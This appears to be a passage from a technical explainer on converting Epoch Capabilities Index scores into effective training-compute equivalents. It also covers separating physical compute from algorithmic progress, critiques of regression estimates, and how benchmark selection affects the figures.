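| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 11.2 | 11× |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 15.8 | 28× |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 14.9 | 23× |

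GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were released almost a year apart but have nearly the same score. Starting the trend at Claude 3 Opus instead of GPT-4 leaves out a period when the highest score barely rose, so the estimated growth rate more than doubles.

Short periods give even stranger results. The record rose by 0.3 points in the two months between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which works out at 1.4× a year. It rose by 3.2 points in the seven weeks between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, which works out at 140× a year. Fitting a line through all the record-setting models over at least a year or two gives a much steadier rate.

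The trend since September 2024 is best suited to estimating current growth. For the whole period since GPT-4, the total factor between two named models is better than a yearly rate, because the pace changed during that period. A forecast should show what happens both if the faster trend continues and if it doesn't. Epoch AI's trend line reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a prediction interval from 166 to 176. At k = 4.76, that interval alone gives a range of 9 × 10²⁸ to 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

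### What to state with the result

An equivalent needs enough detail for another person to repeat the calculation:

- The index, its edition and the fitting method. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes a fit with 59 benchmarks and 264 models, about one and a half times as many of each as in the 2025 paper, and a different mix of benchmarks can change the answer.
- The reference model, with its score and its training compute, and whether the compute figure is published or estimated.
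- The value of k, its unit, and the families and edition behind it.
- A range from at least the lowest and highest single-family values of k.
- The date of the score and, for a growth rate, the start and end dates.

Different versions of the index can share a name, so a score needs a reference model and a k from the same version. Anthropic has its own version, which combines internal and external benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method the company used when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and a k measured on the general index doesn't apply to them.

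It also helps to round to one significant figure, since a second would suggest precision that the method doesn't have. For Astra, a complete statement could read: "GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on the general ECI in September 2026. GPT-4's recipe would need about 10²⁹ FLOP to reach that score, with a range of 3 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³⁰. This assumes that GPT-4 scores 126.2, that it took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and that k is 4.76 ECI points, the mean for three Llama families in Epoch AI's September 2026 table. The range uses the lowest and highest k among those families."

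## Separate physical compute from the algorithmic residual

Effective compute grows when developers train with more physical compute, and also when they get more capability out of each FLOP. A total such as 26× a year combines the two. To separate them, we divide the total by the growth in physical compute, or subtract in logarithms:

ln(growth in effective compute) = ln(growth in physical compute) + residual

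This identity follows from the recipe line, S = k × ln(F) + b. Suppose ln(F) rises by f a year and the recipe offset b rises by Δb a year, while k stays fixed. The score then rises by g = k × f + Δb a year, and dividing by k gives

g/k = f + Δb/k

The left side is the growth in effective compute, f is the growth in physical compute, and Δb/k is the algorithmic residual. The residual is inferred by subtracting f from the left side, not observed directly, and better algorithms are only one part of it.

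For the whole-period trend in the 2025 paper, g/k is 3.27, or 26× a year. If physical compute grew fivefold a year, f is ln(5) ≈ 1.61. Subtracting f from g/k leaves 1.66, so the residual is exp(1.66), or about 5× a year. The table repeats the calculation for two other totals and for slower growth in physical compute.

| Total growth per year | Residual if physical compute grew 5× | 3× | 2× |
|---|---|---|---|
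| 26× (whole period, k = 0.168 raw) | 5× | 9× | 13× |
| 43× (after April 2024, k = 4.00 points) | 9× | 14× | 21× |
| 19× (reasoning models, k = 4.76 points) | 4× | 6× | 9× |

Subtracting physical growth also magnifies errors in k. If the true k is 10% lower than 0.168, the logarithm of the total rises by 11%, from 3.27 to 3.64. The logarithm of physical growth stays at 1.61, so the logarithm of the residual rises by 22%, and the residual increases from about 5× to almost 8× a year.

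### The two-step estimate

Ho and colleagues separated physical compute from the algorithmic residual for each model instead of dividing one growth rate by another. They measured k within model families and got an average of 0.168. They then calculated b = S − k × ln(F) for every non-distilled model with a compute estimate, and fitted a line to b against release date for the models at the capability frontier.

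Three models show how the second step works. The scores come from the 2025 paper and the compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Release | Score | FLOP | k × ln(F) | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 9.79 | −8.19 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 2.51 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10.33 | −7.82 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | 1 × 10²⁶ | 10.06 | −7.41 |

Only differences in b matter. GPT-5's b is 0.78 higher than GPT-4's, so its recipe is exp(0.78/0.168) ≈ 100 times as efficient. This agrees with the earlier conversion, in which GPT-5 had 520 times GPT-4's effective compute. Physical compute accounts for a factor of about 5, and dividing it out leaves about 100. The efficiency gain averages about 7× a year over 2.4 years.

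Grok 4 came out a month before GPT-5, but its b is only 0.37 higher than GPT-4's. Grok 4 reached its score mostly with more compute. The same calculation gives about 2.6× a year for it. A trend line fitted to frontier models averages over differences this large.

Across the frontier models in their data, Ho and colleagues found that b rises by 0.297 raw units a year. Their central estimate is therefore that the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The frontier score rose by 0.55 a year, so the remaining 0.253 came from physical compute, which implies that physical compute grew by a factor of exp(0.253/0.168), or about 4.5, each year.

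The estimate ranges from 1× to 50× across the three families, mostly because of k. With a lower k, compute explains less of the rise in scores, so Δb is larger, and dividing Δb by the smaller k raises the estimate further.

Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the highest b at any given time. For these, the compute requirement falls about ninefold a year, with estimates from 3× to 40×. This trend leaves out models like Grok 4 that reach the frontier through size, so it is closer to the pace of the most efficient developers. But underestimating a model's compute or overstating its score raises b, so choosing record values also selects for errors. If compute figures have become less reliable over time, this would exaggerate the trend.

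### Why the other fits disagree

The appendix to the 2025 paper gives several alternative fits, with central estimates from 2.7× to 20× a year. As a check, the last column of the table below shows the residual calculated as exp(0.55/k)/4.5. Every row uses the same frontier trend (0.55 a year) and implied physical growth (4.5×), so only k varies.

| Fit | k | Rise in b per year | Yearly fall in compute | 95% interval | From k alone |
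|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of three families | 0.168 | 0.297 | 6× | 1–50× across families | 5.9× |
| LLaMA only | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 2–10× | 4.7× |
| Llama 2 only | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 1–10× | 3.5× |
| Llama 3.1 only | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 7–50× | 22× |
| Distilled models included | 0.1625 | 0.3 | 5× | – | 6.6× |
| Pooled k | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× | 2.7× |
| Pooled k, models with highest b | 0.22 | 0.27 | 3.5× | 2.6–4.8× | – |
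| One regression on compute and date | about 0.12 | 0.37 | 20× | 7–40× | 19× |

The values in the last column are close to almost every estimate. The fits therefore have fairly similar growth rates for scores and compute, but differ in how much of the rise in scores they attribute to compute.

The pooled fits estimate k from a single line through all models. That k is probably too high, so Ho and colleagues expected these fits to understate the residual. The 2.7× figure is based on the most capable models, and the 3.5× figure is based on those with the highest b.

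Including distilled models should raise the residual, since their listed compute leaves out the teacher's, but the estimate barely moved. This is only weak evidence that distillation doesn't matter, because developers often don't disclose it and the main sample probably already included some distilled models. Ho and colleagues suspect that OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5, and many recent models learned from unknown amounts of synthetic text.

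The single regression on compute and date is the simplest of these methods, but it has a serious problem with its data.

### When compute and date rise together

Collinearity means that two explanatory variables move so closely together that a regression can't separate their effects. An example is a set of four hypothetical models released a year apart, each trained with five times the compute of the last.

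| Model | Year | FLOP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 × 10²³ | 1.00 |
| B | 1 | 5 × 10²³ | 1.57 |
| C | 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.15 |
| D | 3 | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 2.72 |

The score rises by about 0.574 a year. Any k and Δb for which 1.61 × k + Δb = 0.574 will fit all four models perfectly. Here are three such pairs:

| k | Δb per year | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.22 | 2.7× |
| 0.17 | 0.30 | 5.9× |
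| 0.12 | 0.38 | 24× |

The regression can distinguish the three pairs only if the data include a model off the path, such as a fifth model, E, released in year 3 with just 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The three pairs predict that E will score 2.01, 2.17 and 2.34, respectively. If E scores 2.17, the regression recovers the middle pair.

The answer now depends entirely on E. If distillation from a larger model raised E's score from its true value of 2.17 to 2.34, the regression gives 24× a year instead of 5.9×. An error of 0.17 raw units, or about 4 ECI points, in one model's score quadruples the result.

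The regression in the 2025 paper is less fragile than this because real data contain many small and large models from the same year. Its interval of 7× to 40× accounts for the random noise that collinearity amplifies, but not for small recent models that systematically perform better than expected from their listed compute. The regression relies most on those models to separate the effect of compute from the effect of date.

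### Whitfill's objection

A regression on compute and date also assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) showed that this assumption can bias the estimate in either direction. The note examines *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 paper on next-token prediction.

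That paper models a language model's loss, its average prediction error. In Whitfill's simplified version, only the amount of training data D limits performance:

ln(L) = ln(B) − β × ln(D) − β_year × (Y − Y₀) − β × ε

L is the loss, B is a constant, and Y − Y₀ is the number of years since a reference date. β measures how much additional data helps, and β_year measures how much the loss falls each year with the same amount of data. The rate of progress is β_year/β. The last term, ε, is how much better a developer's software is than the average for that year. The 2024 paper has no such term.

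Leaving ε out is harmless if it is unrelated to how much data a developer uses. But developers choose the size of a training run after seeing how well their methods work in smaller tests. If developers with better software also use more data, the regression attributes some of the software's benefit to data, so it overestimates β and underestimates the rate of progress. If they use less data, both errors are reversed.

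Whitfill found plausible arguments that companies with better algorithms use more training compute, and that they use less. A company with a strong data-engineering team may have both the largest datasets and the best algorithms. But a company whose algorithms already put it ahead has less reason to pay for a huge training run, while a rival with worse algorithms may need one to catch up. GPT-5 and Grok 4 fit the second pattern, though one pair of models can't establish it.

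Whitfill ran simulations to see how large the bias could be, using the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The regression's average estimate was 16.5% a year when the correlation between software quality and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume, and he warned against taking the exact sizes seriously.

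He compares a β of about 0.37, from experiments that vary the data while keeping the algorithm fixed, with a β of about 0.04, from the 2024 paper's regression. Because β is in the denominator, using the smaller value could overstate the logarithmic growth rate by a factor of about nine. If so, a compute requirement that seemed to halve every eight months would halve every six years, and a gain of 2.8× a year would shrink to about 1.12×.

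Whitfill called this a first pass. The two values of β could differ for many reasons besides selection, and the 2024 paper attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its dataset. The calculation also corrects β but not β_year, although a bias in one would change the other. The calculation is better evidence of a problem with the regression than of a true rate of 12% a year.

The objection is weaker against the two-step estimate. Ho and colleagues measured k within families so that differences between recipes would not distort it, and differences between developers mostly appear as scatter in b. If we repeat Whitfill's comparison using the capability score, the regression implies a k of about 0.12 and the families average 0.168, a gap of 1.4-fold rather than ninefold. The gap is in the same direction as in his example, so 20× a year is probably too high.

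The choice of models can still bias the result. A model can reach the frontier through a good training recipe or a lot of compute, and if that mix changes over time, the trend in b changes too. The sample also excludes models with no public compute estimate.

In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho, lead author on both papers, accepted much of the criticism and called it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thought severalfold progress each year was likely, because different methods, estimates from computer vision, and statements from AI companies all supported that rate. This defence is modest because most of those methods rely on similar observational data and could share a bias.

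His best example avoids part of the problem by comparing two OpenAI models, so differences between companies can't explain the result. The gpt-oss-20b model, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Using the relationship between compute and MMLU scores in other GPT models, he calculated an efficiency gain of 2–5× a year. This estimate depends on a single benchmark.

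Ho and Whitfill's earlier article, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), argues that existing evidence can't show how much progress comes from better data rather than better algorithms, because nobody controlled which of the two changed. It proposes experiments that vary one at a time, and others that give researchers randomly assigned compute budgets. It also concedes that testing an innovation at frontier scale takes a frontier-sized training run.

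### How fast did physical compute grow?

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. Dividing 26× by each end of that interval gives residuals of 6.6× and 4.4×, a small spread compared with the effect of k.

A bigger problem is that this trend follows different models from the capability trend. It tracks the top five models by training compute, and the models with the most compute often don't have the highest scores. Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly beat the best models from other companies. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. At 5× a year, compute would have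 grown 56-fold over that period.

The identity requires the compute of the models whose scores make up the trend. A threefold rise in compute over two and a half years is about 1.6× a year. GPT-5 used about five times GPT-4's compute and came 2.4 years later, which is about 2× a year. For scores up to mid-2025, the 2× column in the first table is therefore more accurate than the 5× column, even though 5× a year is a sound estimate for the largest runs.

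GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. GPT-5 scores 0.56 raw units higher, which converts to about 28 times the effective compute at k = 0.168. If GPT-5 did use less compute, the physical term is negative and the algorithmic residual is more than 28×. For example, if GPT-4.5 used twice as much compute as GPT-5, the residual is about 56×.

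Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training a smaller model. Until reasoning models appeared, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The new reasoning techniques let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could be matched by one that cost $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train.

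For 2026, the physical term is mostly guesswork, because the developers of the leading closed models haven't disclosed their training compute. The largest run in Epoch AI's published summary is still Grok 4's, from July 2025. If the largest run has kept growing fivefold a year since then, it reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs after GPT-5, which would make physical growth faster than 2× a year for a time.

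Compute growth could also slow because training runs may stop getting longer. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and argues that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile. On current trends, developers would reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from 5× a year to about 3.6×.

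Overestimating growth in physical compute lowers the residual by the same factor, and vice versa. If physical compute grew 2.5× a year and an analyst assumes 5×, the residual comes out at half its true value. An error that scales every model's compute by the same factor cancels, because the residual depends only on growth. But if Epoch AI's estimates were accurate for 2023 models and a third of the true values for 2026 models, the missing compute would look like an efficiency gain of 3^(1/3), or about 1.4× a year, even if no training recipe had improved.

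### What ends up in the residual

**Better data** is part of the residual because the definition of a recipe includes the data. It may also be the largest part. In the newsletter, Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If efficiency grew 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3's recipe would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two models have broadly similar architectures. He finds it easier to believe that much of the gain came from filtered, purchased and synthetic data, an argument he credits to the researcher Beren Millidge. Companies now spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning.

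When a model is trained by distillation or on synthetic data from a larger model, the usual count of its training compute leaves out the larger model's compute. Part of the apparent algorithmic gain is therefore physical compute used by the larger model.

Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, used to take about 1% of total compute, so leaving it out barely changed the count. One estimate in Epoch AI's article on GPT-5 is that developers were increasing reasoning post-training compute tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training compute, it would equal pre-training compute in eight months. At that point, counting only pre-training would miss half the physical compute and double the algorithmic residual.

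**Compute during use.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 gains 4.4 ECI points from extended thinking, which converts to a factor of two to three in effective training compute, with no extra training. Training a model to use thinking time well is a real improvement in the training recipe. But the thinking also uses compute on every question, which the training compute count doesn't include.

Developers run many smaller tests before a final training run, but the usual count of training compute covers only the final run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The improvements these tests produced belong in the residual, which doesn't measure the spending behind them.

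Running chips closer to their peak speed doesn't change the number of FLOP a training recipe needs, so it shouldn't count as algorithmic progress. It can be miscounted that way when the compute estimate assumes the wrong utilisation. If Epoch AI assumes 30% utilisation and the developer achieves 50%, the true compute is about 1.7 times the estimate, and the difference appears as algorithmic progress.

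When a newer recipe has a steeper line, its advantage grows with scale, so adding compute alone raises the residual. With the slopes used earlier, 0.168 for the old recipe and 0.20 for the new one, fivefold annual growth in compute contributes a factor of about 1.36 a year to the residual.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that this last effect could dominate. It estimates an efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1× a year, and attributes 88% of it, measured in logarithms, to changes whose benefit depends on scale. The experiments were small, so the exact share is uncertain, but if it is roughly right, a forecaster who models a halt in physical compute growth can't assume the residual will keep growing at the same rate.

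### A best guess and a dissent

Ho's best guess in the newsletter, which he didn't derive from a formula, is that software progress runs at about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, counting all training compute. This is higher than the central estimate of 6× in the paper he led, partly because earlier estimates captured little of the progress in post-training. For post-training alone, he cites an earlier estimate that the first reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests, and an informal figure of 3× a year from Anthropic.

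The guess of a 10× residual fits the capability trend if physical compute for the best models grew slowly. With physical growth of 2× a year, the total would be 20×, close to the 19× from the September 2026 scores and slopes. With physical growth of 5×, the total would be 50×. *From AGI to ASI* puts growth in the largest training runs at about 4× a year and conservatively estimates total growth in effective compute at 10×, which leaves only 2.5× for algorithms.

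*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, takes a more radical dissenting view. It argues that, apart from the Transformer itself, improvements to the core learning algorithm have probably totaled less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. It attributes two- to threefold to mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5-fold to five other well-known changes combined, and perhaps another twofold to tricks that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* did not test. Its author has no experience training language models and had recently raised the total from 3–5× after readers' comments.

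The post tests its account on nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73 seven years later, a 600-fold reduction. The post suggests that sixfold came from cheaper hardware, fivefold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from better use of the hardware and eightfold from better data. These are guesses chosen to multiply to 600. If they are right, algorithms and data together reduced the cost 40-fold, or 1.7× a year, and algorithms alone reduced it by about 1.26× a year.

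*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure for a similar comparison, with algorithmic progress cutting the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. Training time can also fall because software uses the chips better, so it isn't an exact measure of FLOP. Both comparisons use a GPT-2-level model, where gains that depend on scale would be small.

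Much of the disagreement between the post and Ho is about what counts as progress. A residual of 6× or 10× a year is compatible with slow improvement in learning algorithms if data, distillation and reinforcement learning account for the rest. The post's categories allow for this, since it treats paid expert data as important without quantifying it and doesn't try to express reasoning training as an efficiency gain. The broad residual is the right quantity for converting ECI scores, because the scores reflect all of these changes, but it's probably too high for predicting what researchers could achieve with a fixed supply of data and compute.

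Forecasts of whether AI systems could speed up their own development depend heavily on the size of the residual. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human researchers. Progress kept accelerating in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved most slowly, and in 85% of the fifth where it improved fastest. Published estimates of the rate of improvement differ by an order of magnitude, and knowing the true rate would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. Cunningham and colleagues name the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies as one of the few biggest unknowns, and think the companies could measure and publish it.

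## Test how the choice of benchmarks changes the answer

Every equivalent so far depends on which benchmarks Epoch AI collected. A different collection would change the scores, the compute slope k and the yearly gain, even with the same models. An analyst can measure how much by repeating the whole calculation with different sets of benchmarks.

### How benchmarks get their weight

The ECI gives more weight to the benchmarks "that carry the most signal", according to Epoch AI, but nobody assigns these weights. We can work out roughly what "signal" means here from the equations of the Bayesian fit.

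If a model's expected score on a benchmark is μ, one extra point of capability raises that score by about α × μ(1 − μ), where α is the benchmark's slope. Actual scores scatter around μ with a standard deviation of 2n√(μ(1 − μ)), where n is the benchmark's noise level. Dividing the scatter by the rise gives the error in capability that remains after one benchmark result:

error in capability ≈ 2n / (α√(μ(1 − μ)))

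The weight of a result is roughly one over the square of its error:

weight ≈ α² × μ(1 − μ) / (4n²)

Doubling the slope quadruples the weight, and doubling the noise cuts it to a quarter. The weight also depends on the model's score, because μ(1 − μ) is largest at 50% and shrinks towards zero as the score approaches 0% or 100%. The table compares ARC-AGI and WeirdML, assuming they are equally noisy. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08.

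| Model's ECI | ARC-AGI's weight relative to WeirdML's |
|---|---|
| 120 | 0.3× |
| 130 | 1.4× |
| 145 | 6.9× |
| 160 | 1.6× |
| 170 | 0.4× |

ARC-AGI has far more influence on models near its difficulty, and WeirdML has more influence on models well above or below it.

*A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, explains that a benchmark's slope reflects how the designer chose the questions. A steep slope therefore doesn't make a benchmark more important in practice. A thousand questions of similar difficulty separate models sharply within a narrow range, while varying the difficulty widely covers a wider range with less precision.

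The precision of an ECI estimate from a single result depends on the score. According to the post, a score of 50% on the private FrontierMath Tier 4 set would imply an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% would imply 176, give or take 4, so it would get about 1/28 as much weight. The post's estimates assume the same noise at every score, with the caveat that this works poorly near 0% and 100%. With the scatter used in the Bayesian fit, the 95% score would get about a fifth as much weight as the 50% score.

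The number of models tested on each benchmark matters too. The 2025 paper averages about 35 scores per benchmark. A benchmark with 100 results directly affects the scores of ten times as many models as one with ten results, and the fit can estimate its difficulty and slope much more reliably.

### Counting one benchmark twice

A benchmark also gains weight if someone splits it into two arbitrary halves, because the fit then in effect counts it twice, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge.

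In the earlier example, a model scores 59% on WeirdML and 48% on ARC-AGI, and the least-squares fit gives it an ECI of about 145.6. If we split WeirdML into halves and the model scores 59% on each, its ECI rises to about 146.1. At a k of 4.76 points, that raises the model's compute equivalent by about 11%, even though we have learned nothing new about the model.

If a benchmark is split in half, the Bayesian fit counts a model's specialisation twice. A model that is unusually good at the skill the benchmark tests will beat its expected score on both halves, and the fit treats the two results as independent evidence. The fit does estimate each benchmark's noise, which could help if the noise came only from having few questions, because each half would then be noisier than the whole and get less weight.

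Real collections contain milder versions of this problem. The data behind the ECI include FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 and FrontierMath Tier 4 as separate benchmarks. They also include OSWorld and OSUniverse, which both test whether a model can operate a computer through its screen.

Other duplicates may be harder to spot from their names. *A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks*, another LessWrong post, groups benchmarks in Epoch AI's data by whether the same models do well on them. Residuals, the actual scores minus the scores the ECI predicts, are better than raw scores for detecting duplicates. Scores on nearly all benchmarks rise together as models improve, so comparing raw scores would make almost any two benchmarks look related.

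### Dropping benchmarks at random

Ho and colleagues tested their growth estimate 100 times, each time removing some of the benchmarks at random, refitting the scores and measuring the yearly gain at the frontier. The median gain was 0.54 raw units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full set, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. With k fixed at 0.168, that range corresponds to growth in effective compute of about 13× to 45× a year.

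This is good evidence that no small group of benchmarks produces the upward trend. The paper doesn't state what share of the benchmarks each draw removed, which makes it harder to judge how demanding the test was, since removing a tenth of them would be a much weaker test than removing half.

Randomly removing benchmarks also can't correct a bias in how the full set was selected. Epoch AI prefers benchmarks that are economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the top models score poorly on them. If so, every random subset has the same bias. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the index measures a tendency to score well across benchmarks, which may be a distorted measure of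 general capability.

### Growth depends on a ratio

The removal test varies only one of the two numbers needed for the conversion. Yearly growth in effective compute is exp(g/k), where g is the yearly gain in score. Both g and k come from benchmark scores, so removing benchmarks can change both. The table shows four invented draws.

| Draw | g | Refitted k | Growth if k stays at 0.168 | Growth with refitted k |
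|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.153 | 20× | 26× |
| B | 0.62 | 0.190 | 40× | 26× |
| C | 0.55 | 0.140 | 26× | 51× |
| D | 0.55 | 0.200 | 26× | 16× |

In draws A and B, the new benchmarks shrink or stretch the whole scale. This change cancels in the ratio, so a test with fixed k shows a false disagreement. In draws C and D, the gain at the frontier stays the same but the reference family's slope changes. A test with fixed k gives the same result for both, although their growth rates differ threefold. The range of 13× to 45× could therefore be too wide or too narrow.

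g also varies with the mix of subjects. Suppose models gain 0.4 units a year in one domain and 0.7 in another, and that k is 0.20 in both. Effective compute grows by exp(0.4/0.20), or about 7×, a year in the first domain and by exp(0.7/0.20), or about 33×, in the second. An index that weights the two equally gains 0.55 a year, which converts to about 16×. The figure is about 23× if three-quarters of the weight goes to the faster domain and about 11× if only a quarter does, and all of these figures are correct for their own benchmarks.

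k can also differ between domains, so a faster gain in scores doesn't necessarily mean faster growth in effective compute. If k were 0.12 in the slower domain and 0.21 in the faster one, growth in effective compute would be about 28× in both. Scores in the faster domain would rise more quickly only because they respond more to compute.

### Old and new models take different tests

The estimate of k uses small, old models, while the lead S − S₀ usually involves a new, strong one. A benchmark can link the old and new models directly only if both have been tested on it and scored well away from 0% and 100%.

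The release dates suggest that this seldom happens. The 2025 paper's appendix lists 39 benchmarks, one more than its stated total. Sixteen came out before the first LLaMA models, GPQA Diamond came out in November 2023, and the other 22 date from 2024 or 2025. Ho and colleagues also chart how many models were evaluated on both benchmarks in each pair, with the benchmarks ordered by release date. That chart is the right place to look for a gap between the old benchmarks and the new ones.

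Researchers outside Epoch AI who built a four-axis version of the ECI in 2026 had no results from models newer than mid-2024 on the eight benchmarks most typical of older question answering. Most of the models with results on these benchmarks already scored around 90%.

Running the missing tests would be of limited help. All the LLaMA and Llama 2 models were trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP, and models trained with that little compute do little better than guessing on GPQA Diamond. A frontier model would get nearly everything right on the older common-sense tests.

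Benchmarks with shallow slopes can compare models across a wider range of ECI scores. By the logistic equation, expected scores on WeirdML stay between 10% and 90% from an ECI of about 118 to 173. That range includes Llama 3.1 405B, at 129, and GPT-6 Astra, at 166, so WeirdML could link those two models directly. It would be much less useful for LLaMA-65B, whose ECI of about 112 implies a WeirdML score of only 6%. ARC-AGI is as difficult as WeirdML but has a steeper slope, so its range is only about 135 to 156.

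The fit can link the older families to frontier models only indirectly. The small LLaMA models share older benchmarks with models of intermediate strength, which share newer benchmarks with frontier models. An error that shifts all the scores at one end of this chain by the same amount leaves k unchanged, because k depends only on differences within a family. An error that stretches one part of the scale more than another is worse, because it can change those differences.

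The earlier proof that a stretch cancels assumed that the stretch applied equally to all scores. Suppose instead that the fit compresses the part of the scale containing the small LLaMA models by 10% but leaves the frontier unchanged. The measured k is then 10% too low, while the lead is correct. A lead of 40 points converts to a factor of about 4,500 in effective compute with a k of 4.76, but about 11,000 with a k that is 10% lower.

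Adding old data can also affect scores at the frontier. Ho and colleagues repeated their analysis after adding roughly 100 pre-2023 benchmark results that they had left out of the main fit. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 shrank from 1.05 to 0.99 raw units, which lowers the conversion factor from 520 to about 360 if k stays at 0.168. But they didn't report a new k, and part of the change could come from the whole scale shrinking. That part wouldn't affect the conversion factor, because k would shrink in the same proportion.

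The yearly gain fell to 0.42 units, with a 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.46. At the same k, that is about 12× a year instead of 26×. Much of this fall probably reflects slower progress in the added years, so it shouldn't be attributed to benchmark choice alone. Ho and colleagues consider the early scores especially unreliable because few models from that period have enough results.

The two largest Llama 3.1 models are close enough to the frontier to share useful benchmarks with it. This is a reason to give Llama 3.1's slope more attention for frontier models, despite its wide error bars. LLaMA gives a tighter fit within its family, but its link to the frontier is weaker.

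### Indices for single domains

Epoch AI's indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity show how models' scores change when only one kind of benchmark counts. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains the method:

1. Take each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general ECI and hold them fixed.
2. Keep only the benchmarks in the chosen domain.
3. Refit each model's capability to its scores on those benchmarks, using least squares.
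4. Rescale the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

A model needs results on at least two benchmarks in the domain. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 performs on mathematics like a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

The cybersecurity index needs an extra step because the general collection has almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI first adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to the data and refits all the benchmarks jointly, using the older least-squares method. Some models have a cybersecurity score but no general one.

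Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) used these indices to compare the strengths of Anthropic's Claude models. Most generations, including the newer ones, score higher on the software index than on the general one. Their mathematics scores are lower than their general scores, though the gap may be closing. It is less than a point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

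The choice of domain can reverse the order of two models. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering, according to Epoch AI's page of work by researcher Alexander Barry. An index with more coding benchmarks could therefore give Fable 5.1 the larger compute equivalent. The size of the difference would depend on a k measured on the same benchmarks.

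### Why domain scores hide differences in long-run growth

Epoch AI warns against using the domain indices to judge whether models have improved faster at mathematics than at coding, because its method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

Using slopes from the general fit to convert benchmark scores into capability can hide a real difference in progress between domains. Suppose that while the general ECI rises from 130 to 150, models' log-odds rise from 0 to 4 on a mathematics benchmark but only from 0 to 2 on a coding benchmark. The general fit would give the mathematics benchmark a slope of 0.2 and the coding benchmark a slope of 0.1. Dividing by those slopes to convert the scores back into capability gives a 20-point gain in both mathematics (4/0.2) and coding (2/0.1), although mathematics improved twice as fast in log-odds.

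Fixing the same two models at 130 and 150 in every domain removes any remaining difference between those models. Deviations from the shared trend are still visible, such as when a family goes from below average to above average in a domain or a single model jumps ahead. In Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped*, an early version of the cybersecurity index with about fifteen benchmarks put Claude Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend.

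An index fitted only to benchmarks from one domain doesn't need slopes from the general fit. Epoch AI built one from several mathematics benchmarks to study whether AI progress had accelerated. The units of a mathematics index can't be compared with those of a coding index, but the ratio g/k can, because it has no unit. To compare growth in effective compute between the two domains, an analyst would need to measure both g and k in each.

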